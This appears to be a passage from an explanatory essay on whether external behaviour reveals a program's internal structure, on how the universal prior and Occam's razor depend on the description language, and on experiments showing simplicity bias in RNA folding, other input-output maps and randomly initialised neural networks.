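In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood works out how much can be learned from a program's size. Harwood considers a box that takes in strings, returns strings, and seems to compute some function. A lookup table could produce any finite number of correct answers, but it must grow with the number of answers, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. If the box gives more correct answers than a table of its size could hold, it can't be only a table.

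Harwood lets the table compress its entries as well as possible, provided that each input and each output has its own codeword and that the codewords can be told apart. By Kraft's inequality, a table with T entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, then needs at least

T × H bits.

Here H is the *entropy* of the entries, the average of −log2 of each entry's frequency in the table. If all the entries are different, H is log2 T. Suppose the box contains a program of 10,000 bits, and all the inputs and outputs in the test are different. A table with 501 inputs needs at least 9,989 bits, and one with 502 needs at least 10,011, so 502 correct answers are enough to rule out a table of this kind. Repeated outputs have short codewords, so a tester should choose inputs with varied outputs.

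The result depends on what counts as a table. Harwood's formula requires a codeword for every input, which puts the minimum for the addition table above at about 218 billion bits. But that table does not store its inputs and takes only 73 billion bits. So the formula is not a lower limit for tables in which each answer is looked up by its position.

In other cases the limit is far too low, because it leaves out the program that decodes the entries. Harwood imagines a test with a hundred inputs and a hundred outputs, each a billion bits long. Writing out the table takes 200 billion bits, but if all the strings are different, the formula gives only about 1,529 bits. If the inputs are random, the rest of the information about them must be in the decoder.

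A commenter on the post asks about a program that first reduces its input to a remainder or a scrambled code and then consults a small table. Harwood gives the example of a program that calculates the last digit of a number and then looks up that digit's square in a ten-row table. He does not count this as a lookup table, because it is correct for every input and the first step captures something important about the function. He agrees that to rule out the use of a table at *any* point, one would have to base the argument on the number of different outputs. Another commenter says that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup.

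Ruling out a table doesn't show that the box computes the function it seems to compute. It might compute another function that gives the same answers on the test inputs.

### What performance shows about structure

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* does without the program's length by considering an endless series of ever larger environments. It represents each policy as a finite automaton. A lookup table eventually runs out of rows and then always gives the same default action, so in the long run its score can grow no faster than that of a policy that always takes this action. A policy whose score grows faster than that of every fixed action must therefore choose each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton can do this only if it contains at least two different loops.

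This does infer structure from behaviour, but it assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, and no finite test can establish how a score grows for ever. A loop is also very little structure, and the post describes loops as "a long way" from an agent.

Other results measure how much information about the environment a successful policy must carry. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions in each, and assume that all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. They prove that learning which policy is best gives exactly n × log2 m bits of information about the environment. With ten states and four actions, for example, there are 4^10 possible policies. Swapping the names of actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an environment that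 suits another, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of 4^10, or 20 bits.

But a table that lists one of four actions for each of the ten states is also 20 bits long. The theorem holds for both that table and a planner that works out the action each time, and Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form of an internal model.

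We can infer more about a system that meets stronger demands on performance. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports a related theorem by Richens and Everitt that if an agent adapts well enough to every local change in its environment, its responses determine an approximate causal model of the parts that matter to its success. In these results, the evidence for a model is that someone could reconstruct it from the agent's responses, but a large enough table of responses would allow the same reconstruction.

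*The Algorithmic Regulator* uses the universal prior to address a similar question about a *regulator*, a program meant to keep the output of another program, the world, simple. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator lowers the complexity of that output, and let M be the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves in describing the world. The main theorem bounds the posterior probability of any given pair of world and regulator by a constant times 2^(M − Δ). A particular pair that shares little information (low M) is therefore improbable when Δ is large. The paper then infers that low values of M are exponentially unlikely overall. This inference has the same gap as the excess-length theorem, because there may be exponentially many pairs with low M, and their total probability may be large even if each pair is improbable.

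### Speed, origin and organisation

The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A few lines of code can factor a number by trying every possible divisor, but for a 200-digit number this can take about 10^100 steps. If a system returns the factors within a second, it must be using a longer program with better mathematics, or it has the answers stored. The short program no longer fits the observations once response time counts as part of the behaviour.

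A system's origin can matter more than any count of programs. A commenter on *When does external behaviour imply interal structure*, a 2024 post from the same project as Altair's, describes a box with a red button and a wire that carries current while someone presses the button. The box might contain a simple switch, or it might send a radio signal to a nearby receiver, where another circuit does some computations and sends back a signal to close the switch. The commenter says that only an assumption can settle which it is, such as that the box works in the simplest possible way. The author replies that timing may help, because the radio signal causes a delay.

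Knowing how people make such boxes would also help, because engineers do not draw their designs from the universal prior. A manufacturer may put a general-purpose chip in a doorbell because it is cheap, even though it can contain thousands of times as much circuitry as the doorbell needs. If nine in ten doorbells on the market have such a chip, the probability that a given doorbell has one is about 90 per cent, however short the shortest program for ringing a bell is.

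Even if a program is certainly short, we may not know how it is organised. *When does external behaviour imply interal structure* compares two standard ways to sort a list. Insertion sort moves items into place one at a time, while quicksort repeatedly splits the list into smaller and larger items. Both programs take only a few lines and always return the same result. We can't use the universal prior to choose between them if their lengths differ by less than the constants involved, but quicksort is usually far faster on long lists. The post also gives a harder case, a program that wins at the racing game *Mario Kart*. It might track the other players and plan ahead, or it might only react quickly.

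A program may also behave as if it had a world model without containing one as a separate part. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a planner that improves an initial plan in small steps. At each step it draws a random sample of possible world models, scores each by how well it fits the data, and adjusts the plan according to all of them, giving more weight to those with better scores. Flint argues that, with enough computation, it should reach the same plan as an agent that first forms beliefs about the world and then plans. But it never stores a best model or a set of beliefs, so a search of its memory would find neither. Flint suggests that the most efficient version of such a program might have to keep modelling and planning separate, but nobody in the discussion proves this.

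## How much of the answer depends on the description language?

All the lengths compared so far depend on the description language. Switching from one universal machine to another changes K(x) by at most a constant (the *invariance theorem*), but that constant can be larger than the difference someone wants to explain.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. U can run V's programs with the help of an interpreter, a string i such that U does with i followed by p exactly what V does with p. Suppose the shortest such interpreter has c bits. If p is V's shortest program for x, then i followed by p prints x on U and has c + K_V(x) bits, where the subscript names the machine. U's shortest program for x can't be longer than this, so

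K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

V also has an interpreter for U, d bits long, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the larger of c and d. Neither number depends on x, because each interpreter works for every program.

Changing the description language changes the universal prior by at most a constant factor. Every program for x on V becomes a program on U that is c bits longer, so it has 2^(−c) times the weight. U therefore gives x at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V gives it.

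For long strings, the constant hardly matters. If each interpreter is 200 bits long, a string with a complexity of 1,000,000 bits on one machine has a complexity between 999,800 and 1,000,200 bits on the other.

### Reversing a 50-bit advantage

Suppose hypothesis A takes 300 bits on U and hypothesis B takes 350. A's program then has 2^50, or about 10^15, times the weight of B's. Suppose also that B's program begins with a 150-bit routine that is useless for A.

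A machine V has this routine built in. If a program begins with 0, V replaces the 0 with the routine and runs the result as U would. If it begins with 1, V drops the 1 and runs the rest as U would.

| Machine | Length of A | Length of B | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 300 bits | 350 bits | about 10^15 to 1 for A |
| V | 301 bits | 201 bits | about 10^30 to 1 for B |

To run V's programs, U needs an interpreter containing the 150-bit routine and instructions for handling the first bit. If the instructions take 50 bits, the interpreter is 200 bits long. V's interpreter for U is the single bit 1.

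Changing the machine can shift the difference in complexity between two hypotheses by at most c + d bits, because one complexity may fall by c while the other rises by d. Here the limit is 201 bits, so a hypothesis that was 202 bits simpler on U would still be simpler on V. If the interpreters were 200 bits long in both directions, a hypothesis would have to be more than 400 bits simpler on U to guarantee the same result.

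The claim that A is simpler than B is therefore incomplete without a specified language. If A and B predict every observation equally well, the choice of language alone determines which is more probable.

### A one-symbol name for an intricate hypothesis

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a more drastic example. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine, s almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when its program is 0, and responds to 1 followed by y as the ordinary machine responds to y. This machine is also universal, since it can run any ordinary program by adding one bit to it, but it gives s a probability of more than one half.

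The string s could just as well specify some elaborate hypothesis. Kelly points out that for any number of reversals in a simplicity ranking, some machine produces them. According to Sterkenburg, the difference between a given sequence's complexities on two machines "can be literally anything".

Counting limits how many hypotheses can have short descriptions in a language, and that limit is the same on Müller's machine as on any other. It doesn't determine which hypotheses have them.

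The same problem arises with less artificial languages. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence that has begun with ten 0s. In Python, a two-line program prints 0s for ever, while his program for ten 0s followed by 1s takes six lines. In a language whose basic instruction prints ten 0s and then 1s, the second sequence would have the shorter program. This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a colour word that means green until a certain date and blue afterwards.

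Kelly moves the puzzle from the programming language to the measuring instrument. Suppose one instrument writes 0 for green and 1 for blue, so it records a series of green emeralds as a row of 0s. Another writes 0 for grue and 1 for "bleen" (blue until the date and green afterwards), so it records the same emeralds as 0s followed by 1s. Even with an agreed universal machine, the prior's prediction can depend on how the instrument encodes what it detects.

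### Does the difference disappear with more data?

Defenders of the universal prior reply that the constant stops mattering as data accumulate. If U's interpreter for V is 200 bits long, a forecaster who uses U's prior loses at most 200 bits more in total than one who uses V's, where loss is again −log2 of the probability given to what happened. Over a million forecasts, that averages at most 0.0002 bits per forecast. If a computable process generates the data, the two sets of forecasts also converge with probability 1, although Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors there are some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

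This reply assumes the two machines are fixed before the data arrive. But after any number of 0s, someone can construct a machine on which the shortest continuation switches to 1s at the next step. If the next symbol is another 0, that prediction is wrong, but on yet another machine the shortest continuation switches one step later.

The reply also assumes that the long run is what matters, but people usually appeal to simplicity when they have too few data to decide. Kelly observes that more data eventually correct almost any initial bias, so convergence is no reason to start with a bias towards simplicity. He compares this defence to saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

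Neth adds that no one can compute the universal prior. Real forecasters have to use computable approximations, and approximations based on different machines need not converge. He argues that one can appeal to either convergence or practical use, but not both.

The reply fails altogether for questions about hidden structure, because more output never changes the odds between programs that behave identically. If those odds depended on the description language at the start, they still depend on it however much output we observe.

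### Are some languages natural?

A 50-bit lead is guaranteed to survive a change of language only if the two languages' interpreters for each other total fewer than 50 bits, which is about six characters of ordinary text. Setting contrived machines aside and considering only natural programming languages may therefore not be enough, even if their interpreters for one another are short.

Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, accepts that comparing program lengths makes sense within a region of program space where the constants are small, but asks how to choose the region. Choosing the simplest reference machine requires a measure of simplicity, which leads to a regress. If some other principle determines the region, that principle is at least as important as Occam's razor. Goertzel also considers basing the choice on physics, for instance by counting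 a program as simple if a physical system can represent it with little energy. But if scientists discovered the laws of physics by preferring simple theories, the regress returns.

The appeal to natural languages assumes that we already know which languages are natural. Familiar languages may give similar description lengths only because their designers had similar needs. Experience may also have given these languages short expressions for patterns that are common in the world. That would be a good reason to trust them, but it would depend on past experience rather than on counting strings.

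A related reply is that contrived languages themselves need long descriptions. For example, the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate Müller's machine. Müller's machine needs only one bit to emulate the ordinary machine, so the ordinary machine is simple even when measured on Müller's.

But other contrived machines don't have this weakness. For example, a machine U′ could run every program as an ordinary machine U does, except that it prints s whenever U would print the single symbol 0, and 0 whenever U would print s. On U′, s has a short program and 0 has a very long one. To emulate U′, U needs an interpreter of about a million bits, because a much shorter one would give U a short program for s. The same interpreter also lets U′ emulate U, since swapping the two strings twice restores the original output. Specifying either machine on the other therefore takes the same number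 of bits, so the reply works only if we have already chosen the language in which to measure the specification.

### Müller's random walk

Müller tried to use emulation to assign probabilities to the machines themselves, without favouring any at the start. He reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard to emulate, so a random process would seldom arrive at them.

After a universal machine reads one bit, it handles the rest of its input as some other machine would. For example, after reading a 1, the machine that prints s behaves exactly like the ordinary machine. This defines a random walk among all universal machines. Each step follows a bit that leads to another universal machine, chosen by coin toss if both bits do.

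Müller hoped that each machine would take up a fixed share of the walk in the long run, which could serve as the machine's probability. A string's probability would then be the average of its probabilities under all machines, weighted by their shares, and would no longer depend on the choice of machine.

Müller proved that no such shares exist. His proof constructs a series of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. Mi reads i bits, then turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0 and into the next machine in the series otherwise. The chances of moving to the next machine are ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and their product is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M1 has at least a 28 per cent chance of following the series for ever. In the long run, every machine's share tends to zero. He calls this the "Markoff Chaney virus", because each machine in the series mostly emulates a slightly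 modified copy of itself.

A second proof gives a deeper reason for the failure. Renaming the outputs of all machines in the same reversible way doesn't change which machines emulate which, so a string and its renamed version must have equal probabilities. But different renamings can turn a string into any of infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings can't all have the same positive probability.

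The method works for some restricted families of machines. In one, a certain bit sequence resets every machine to the same universal machine, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the reset sequence and the machine, and renaming the outputs turns any such family into another that works equally well.

Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail too. He illustrates this with a box of gas. One physicist may record the particles' positions before their velocities, and another may do the reverse. A computable renaming converts each record into the other, but the complexity of the gas's state depends on which record we use.

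This conclusion goes further than his theorems, which concern one particular random walk. It assumes that all computable renamings are equally legitimate, and the best reply is to deny this. An instrument that detects grue needs some way to tell the date, such as a clock, while one that detects green does not. This physical difference may be a good reason to prefer one encoding, but a prior chosen this way depends on what we already know about instruments.

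### Simplicity or computability?

If everyone agreed on a universal machine, would its prior justify Occam's razor? In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg examines an argument that it would. Universal priors favour sequences with short descriptions, and forecasts based on these priors converge on the truth if the data come from a computable source. The argument's conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

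Sterkenburg objects that the proof of convergence doesn't use the preference for short descriptions. It needs only a prior that gives every computable source some positive weight. Even if the true source has a weight of 2^(−300), the forecaster's extra loss is at most 300 bits in total, so the forecasts still converge.

He supports the objection with a theorem about where universal priors come from. The usual construction feeds fair coin tosses to a universal machine, so a program's weight depends only on its length. If the coin instead gives 0 with probability 90 per cent, a program made of a hundred 0s has weight 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, which makes it far more probable than a program made of twenty 1s, with weight 10^(−20). Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin gives the same collection of priors as the fair one. A prior that looks like a preference for short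 programs on one machine therefore need not look like one on another.

The proof that Occam's razor is reliable depends on the assumption that a computable process generates the data, and simplicity adds nothing to the proof.

He also points out that every forecasting method favors hypotheses that have short descriptions in some code. If a prior gives a hypothesis probability 2^(−n), a suitable code can describe it in about n bits. So the advice to prefer short descriptions doesn't rule out any prior until someone specifies the code.

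A working program also cannot be as reliable as the universal prior. Sterkenburg shows this with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable forecasting method, we can compute a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the method never learns to predict it. Every practical method must therefore fail on some computable patterns, so Sterkenburg recommends asking which patterns a method is suited to.

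Defenders of the universal prior see less of a problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it as the solution to the old problem of choosing prior probabilities, assuming only that the true source is computable. Their strongest argument is that a computable prior can't give high probability to complex hypotheses unless the prior is itself complex. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits computes the prior. If the prior gives some hypothesis a probability of 2^(−20), we can describe the hypothesis with that program, a codeword of about 21 bits, and a fixed decoder, so its complexity can't be much more than 1,021 bits. By the same reasoning, a hypothesis with a complexity of 5,000 bits can't have a prior probability much above 2^(−4,000).

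This argument works in any language, as long as we use the same one for the prior and the hypothesis. It shows that computability does put an upper limit on the probability of complex hypotheses. The limit doesn't guarantee short hypotheses any probability, and it isn't useful for hypotheses shorter than the program for the prior. On Müller's contrived machine, a short program can also compute a prior that gives s a probability of one half.

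### Is a prior that favours simplicity circular?

A Bayesian can explain Occam's razor by giving simple theories high prior probabilities and then applying Bayes' rule. Kelly argues that this isn't a real explanation, because the same procedure would "explain" any other bias. The objection applies whether or not the prior is computable.

He then considers a version that seems fairer. Suppose a simple theory S can be true in only one way, and a complex theory C in 1,000 ways. We give S and C a probability of one half each and divide C's half equally, so each of its ways has a probability of 1/2,000. Evidence then rules out all but one of C's ways, while S and the remaining way both predict that evidence with certainty. The odds, which began even, are now 1,000 to 1 in favour of S.

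But S was initially 1,000 times as probable as the particular way that survived. If we had given all 1,001 possibilities the same probability, the two survivors would have been equally probable after the evidence. Giving the theories equal probabilities means giving the possibilities unequal ones, and vice versa, so Kelly concludes that a Bayesian can only choose which bias to adopt.

The universal prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on how a computer interprets symbols. Kelly finds it hard to imagine how such conventions could help anyone find the truth about particles or galaxies. He says an indicator has to respond to what it indicates, but Occam's razor points to simple theories however complex the truth is, like a thermometer stuck on one reading.

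One answer is that every method of inference has to start somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes Elliott Sober's suggestion that the question of why simplicity should count may have no non-circular answer, just as "why be rational?" may have none. It also cites Richard Swinburne, who considers it an ultimate a priori principle that simplicity is evidence for truth. But Kelly's objection is that circular reasoning would defend any bias equally well, not that it is irrational, and calling simplicity a basic principle doesn't answer that objection.

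The ceiling on computable priors is a better answer because it shows that preferences for simplicity and complexity are not symmetric. A short program can compute a prior that gives substantial probability to a few simple hypotheses, but no short program can do the same for a few very complex ones. Kelly could still reply that the language determines which hypotheses are complex.

Kelly's own defence of the razor is that following it requires the fewest changes of mind. This argument needs no prior, but it doesn't fully escape the difficulty either. The online discussion *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* illustrates the argument with a scientist who has to guess how many kinds of particle exist. A scientist who always gives the number found so far changes the answer once for each new discovery. One who says 12 after seeing 11 may have to go back to 11 if no twelfth appears, which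 is an avoidable change.

A commenter then describes a device that has emitted one particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. If it either always does this or only sometimes does, "always" is simpler in Kelly's sense, because a device that sometimes does it can behave like one that always does, but not the reverse. But one can also describe the observations using "oneicles", which are non-particles up to time 1 and particles afterwards, and similar terms for every later time. These descriptions are symmetrical, so Kelly's criterion no longer favours the regular pattern. According to the commenter, Kelly accepts that his version of the razor gives no advice in this case. His method needs no prior, but it still depends on how the problem is described.

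## Do random sampling experiments find simple outputs more often?

Choosing a specific system fixes the description language, so we can test whether simple outputs are more common. The experimenter feeds the system inputs drawn uniformly at random, records how often each output appears, estimates each output's complexity by compressing it, and plots frequency against complexity. In *‘Simplicity bias’ in science*, Louis compares this to monkeys typing at random into a computer. We can expect them to produce a thousand characters that repeat 0011 far more often than a particular irregular string of the same length, even if we don't know which programming language the computer uses.

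The coding theorem can't be applied directly to real systems, because it concerns universal machines and involves an unknown constant and a complexity that no program can compute. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker result for input–output maps, which are fixed rules that assign an output to every input in some collection.

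### A bound for ordinary systems

Let P(x) be the fraction of inputs that produce the output x. Because the map always gives an answer, a program that contains it can run every input and work out the probability of every output. As with any computable prior, probable outputs must then have short descriptions, in this case relative to the map:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x given the map) + O(1)).

If the map is simple compared with its outputs, knowing it hardly shortens their descriptions, and K(x) can take the place of the complexity given the map. Dingle and colleagues then replace K(x) with a computable estimate, K̃(x), and add two constants that depend on the map:

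P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where ≲ means "is at most about". They call this pattern *simplicity bias*.

Their estimate uses Lempel–Ziv compression. It reads a string in both directions, counts the distinct patterns it has to store each way, and multiplies the average count by log2 of the string's length. A string of fifty 0s is a special case and scores log2 50, or about 5.6.

The constant a converts these scores into bits. If a map has N possible outputs, the bound should fall to about 1/N at the highest complexity score. With the default b = 0, this makes a equal to log2 N divided by that score. A small sample of outputs usually gives a better value of b.

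### RNA, a biological clock and a price

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide that folds back on itself where nucleotides pair up. The roughly 1.3 × 10^33 possible sequences of 55 nucleotides fold into about 10^13 patterns of pairing. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences with standard software and wrote each pattern as 110 bits. They used a separate method to estimate how many sequences fold into each pattern, because there are too many possible patterns for counting repeats in the sample to have worked.

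Their second map was a set of nine differential equations that describes a biological clock. Each of its 15 parameters took one of eight values, from 0.25 to 2 times its usual value, and the researchers sampled a million settings. The output was a curve showing the concentration of one product over time. They wrote it as 50 bits, with 0 where the curve was falling and 1 elsewhere. Most outputs in the sample had probabilities within a factor of 10 or 100 of the bound.

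The financial model describes a price that moves randomly but drifts back towards an average. The inputs were the random movements, and the output recorded whether the price was above a fixed level at each of 40 time steps. All 2^40 outputs are possible, so a = 0.60 implies that the most complex of them scores about 67, even though it can be written out in 40 bits. The constant a corrects for these inflated scores.

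They also tried every rule of up to nine symbols in one of Lindenmayer's rewriting systems, which here draws branching plants.

| Map | Share of outputs that takes half of the inputs | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, 55 nucleotides | under 0.1% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Biological clock | 2% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Financial model | 0.6% | 0.60 | −4.38 |
| Plant-growth rules | 3% | 0.13 | 2.41 |

For RNA, ten more points of complexity lower the bound by a factor of about nine. The sampled data helped set b in all four maps, so the height of each line is partly fitted to those data. The slope is a better test because it comes from the number of outputs and the highest complexity rather than from the frequencies. It matched the data well in all four maps.

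A map can strongly favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues multiplied lists of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 table of random 1s and −1s, then wrote 1 for each total of zero or more and 0 for each negative total. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The table contains 1,024 bits and each output only 32 bits, so the details of the table can determine which outputs are common. Similarly, a contrived universal machine can have an intricate string built into it.

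They then simplified the table by making each row a copy of the row above, shifted by one place, so the first row determined the whole table. Simplicity bias appeared, but only when the first row was very simple. The bound also requires a nonlinear map with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. And the compressor must be able to compress simple outputs, which it can't do with the digits of π.

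*How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) extends the test to shapes that self-assemble from small building blocks according to random rules. In both two and three dimensions, and under three measures of complexity, the highest probability of any shape at a given complexity falls roughly exponentially as complexity rises. The researchers fitted the whole line, including its slope, to lie on or above every point, so the result confirms the shape of the relation but does not test a slope predicted in advance.

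### Simple outputs that rarely appear

The bound limits how common complex outputs can be, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are common. On a universal machine, an output x has probability at least 2^(−K(x)), because its shortest program contributes that much. An ordinary map may have no input corresponding to that program, so a simple output can be rare or even impossible.

In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) showed that such outputs can arise only from unusually simple inputs. Given the map, we can identify any input by its output and its position among the inputs that produce that output.

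Suppose the inputs have 30 bits, an output has a complexity of 10 bits, and only 32 inputs produce it. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on the output's probability is 1 in 1,024, but its actual probability is 32/2^30, or about 1 in 34 million, which is 15 bits below the bound. Each of the 32 inputs can be described in about 15 bits, with 10 for the output and 5 to identify the input among the 32, so its description is also about 15 bits shorter than the input itself.

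Few inputs can be shortened that much, so the total probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound is at most 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, this is 1 in 512. A map may have many simple but rare outputs, yet a random input seldom produces any of them.

Dingle and colleagues tested this on systems small enough for them to try every input, including RNA sequences of 15 nucleotides. Two of the possible structures are

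((.(.(...).).))

.((.((...)).)).

where matching brackets are paired nucleotides and dots are unpaired ones. Both are symmetrical and have the same estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, but the second is about 560 times as probable. The first has several isolated pairs, which are physically unstable, so only specially ordered sequences fold into it. The most complex of those sequences scores 8.6 bits, compared with 21.4 for the second structure.

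Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, report simple but rare outputs in essentially every map that shows simplicity bias. These outputs also appear when researchers try every input, so small samples aren't the cause. The compressor isn't the cause either, because if it missed a pattern, it would score a simple output as complex, which would put the output too high above the line rather than too far below it.

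One cause is that some simple patterns are hard for a particular map to produce, like the isolated pairs in RNA. Alaskandarani and Dingle give another example, using World Bank data. They convert each series into 16 bits that show whether each value is above or below the series' average. The strings 1111111011111111 and 0000000011111111 have the same estimated complexity, but the second is about a thousand times as common. Almost any steady rise produces it, whereas the first requires a single very low value among high ones.

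Biased parts can have the same effect. If a coin lands 0 with probability 80 per cent, thirty 0s in a row have a probability of about 1 in 800, and thirty 1s about 1 in 10^21. The two strings are equally simple, but they are the most and least probable strings of that length. Alaskandarani and Dingle suspect that many natural outputs consist of roughly independent parts that behave like flips of such a coin. In three of their four maps, they also found that strings of equal complexity tended to be rarer the more often they switched between 0 and 1. A coarse measure of complexity can add to the scatter by giving the same score to outputs whose true complexities differ.

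To see how much these outputs weaken predictions, they took 10,000 pairs of outputs from each map and guessed that the simpler output in each pair was more probable. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Map | Correct when random inputs choose the pair | Correct when all observed outputs are equally likely to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton, 30-bit outputs | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
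| RNA, 35 nucleotides | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomials | 82% | 73% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for every map except the automaton, because the researchers did not sample the others thoroughly and missed many rare outputs. The automaton's 63 per cent is therefore the most reliable guide to how well simplicity predicts probability for two outputs picked from a complete list. Scientists who compare two theories haven't usually obtained them by running random inputs, so their situation may be closer to picking from a complete list, where prediction is harder. Alaskandarani and Dingle conclude that Occam's razor remains valid for such maps but has weaker support than on a universal machine.

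### Is the largest group of programs the simplest?

Woodward, Evans and Dempster, in *A Syntactic Justification for Occam's razor*, treat programs as hypotheses and group together those that compute the same function, such as "x=x+1" and "x=1+x". If every program up to some size is equally probable, the most probable function that fits the data is the one with the most programs. On their account, the simplest hypothesis predicts well because it happens to belong to the largest group, not because it is short.

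They assume the uniform draw and did not sample any programs. They base the link between simplicity and group size on experiments that William Langdon published in 1999. Their proof's premise is that one function has more programs than another if and only if it is simpler. Dividing these program counts by the total number of programs turns them into probabilities, so the premise already contains nearly all of the conclusion.

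The premise is also too strict because it implies that equally simple functions have equally many programs. The two RNA structures are a counterexample to the similar rule that equally simple structures have equally many sequences.

Woodward and colleagues suggest that groups differ in size partly because some operations, such as addition, give the same result in any order. But this often gives complex functions more versions, since a program can add two numbers in 2 orders and ten numbers in 3,628,800. Simple functions get extra versions from having more room for padding.

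### Neural networks with random parameters

A neural network computes a function that depends on its *parameters*, a large set of adjustable numbers. Many parameter settings can give the same function, so choosing the settings at random defines a prior over functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this prior and then changed it to see whether the network learned less well.

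Mingard and colleagues used Boolean functions of seven inputs, which give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven bits. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. Writing the answers in order turns each function into a string of 128 bits, and they estimated the complexity of that string with the Lempel–Ziv method. Their neural network had ten layers of 40 units each. They drew its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

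The network's parameters came from a bell curve centred on zero. When the standard deviation was 1, a function's probability fell by about half with each extra bit of complexity, so any particular simple function was far more probable than any particular complex one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity.

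Larger random parameters weakened the bias. With a standard deviation of 8, the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 2^(−128), so each of these simple functions had a probability of roughly one in 30 trillion. Complex functions were so much more numerous that random parameters almost always produced one.

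The researchers next trained the networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. Each network saw the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs and trained until it got them all right. There are 2^64 functions that fit those answers, and one chosen uniformly at random would get half of the remaining answers wrong on average. On simple targets, the network with the strong bias made far fewer errors than the one with the weak bias. It typically settled on functions simpler than the target, while the other settled on more complex ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

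In another test, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen level of complexity. Raising this limit above the target's complexity made a learner with no bias steadily worse, as the union bound suggests, because more wrong functions could fit the examples. Raising the limit made little difference to the strongly biased network, which rarely found the complex functions even when they were allowed.

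Changing the spread of the parameters might also affect how training proceeds, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the prior caused the difference. A separate calculation supports that explanation. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior at each level of complexity by the chance that good functions at that level would fit the training examples. The result closely predicted how complex the trained networks' functions were. They could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so the experiment only shows the effect of weakening it.

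An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports similar results for two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. More layers and larger initial parameters led to more errors on new images. A sample of 20,000 random parameter settings on MNIST also showed that larger parameters shifted the prior towards complex functions. These networks were too big for the full Bayesian calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is less direct.

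Sterkenburg questions how much such results owe to Solomonoff's theory, because any predictor that people can run must use some computable measure of description length. The score in the experiment also depends on the order of the 128 inputs. In a scrambled order, a function that copies its first input would look irregular. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, so the finding does not depend on one compressor, although people also chose those measures.

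### Does training resemble random sampling?

If random parameters already favour functions that predict well, gradient descent may add little. One test is to draw parameters repeatedly until a network fits all its training examples, then check its answers on new ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two recent studies with opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew networks this way, using at most 32 training examples, and found that they predicted worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular physics on larger data sets. In many of their models, most networks that fitted the training data predicted about as well as trained networks or better.

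Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks that sort images into ten categories, with between about 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each either 1 or −1. Because drawing such networks at random until one fits would take far too long, they used a random walk that changes a few parameters at a time and tends to avoid levels of accuracy it has already visited often. They used the strength of this avoidance to work out how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the number of training images increased from 30 to 300 to 600.

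This supports the view that the prior explains much of what networks learn when they have enough data, at least for small networks with two-valued parameters. With few examples, gradient descent adds something random sampling lacks. In both cases, how well a network predicts depends on the task as well as the prior. Averaged over all possible targets, the strongly biased, weakly biased and unbiased learners in the Boolean experiment would do equally badly.

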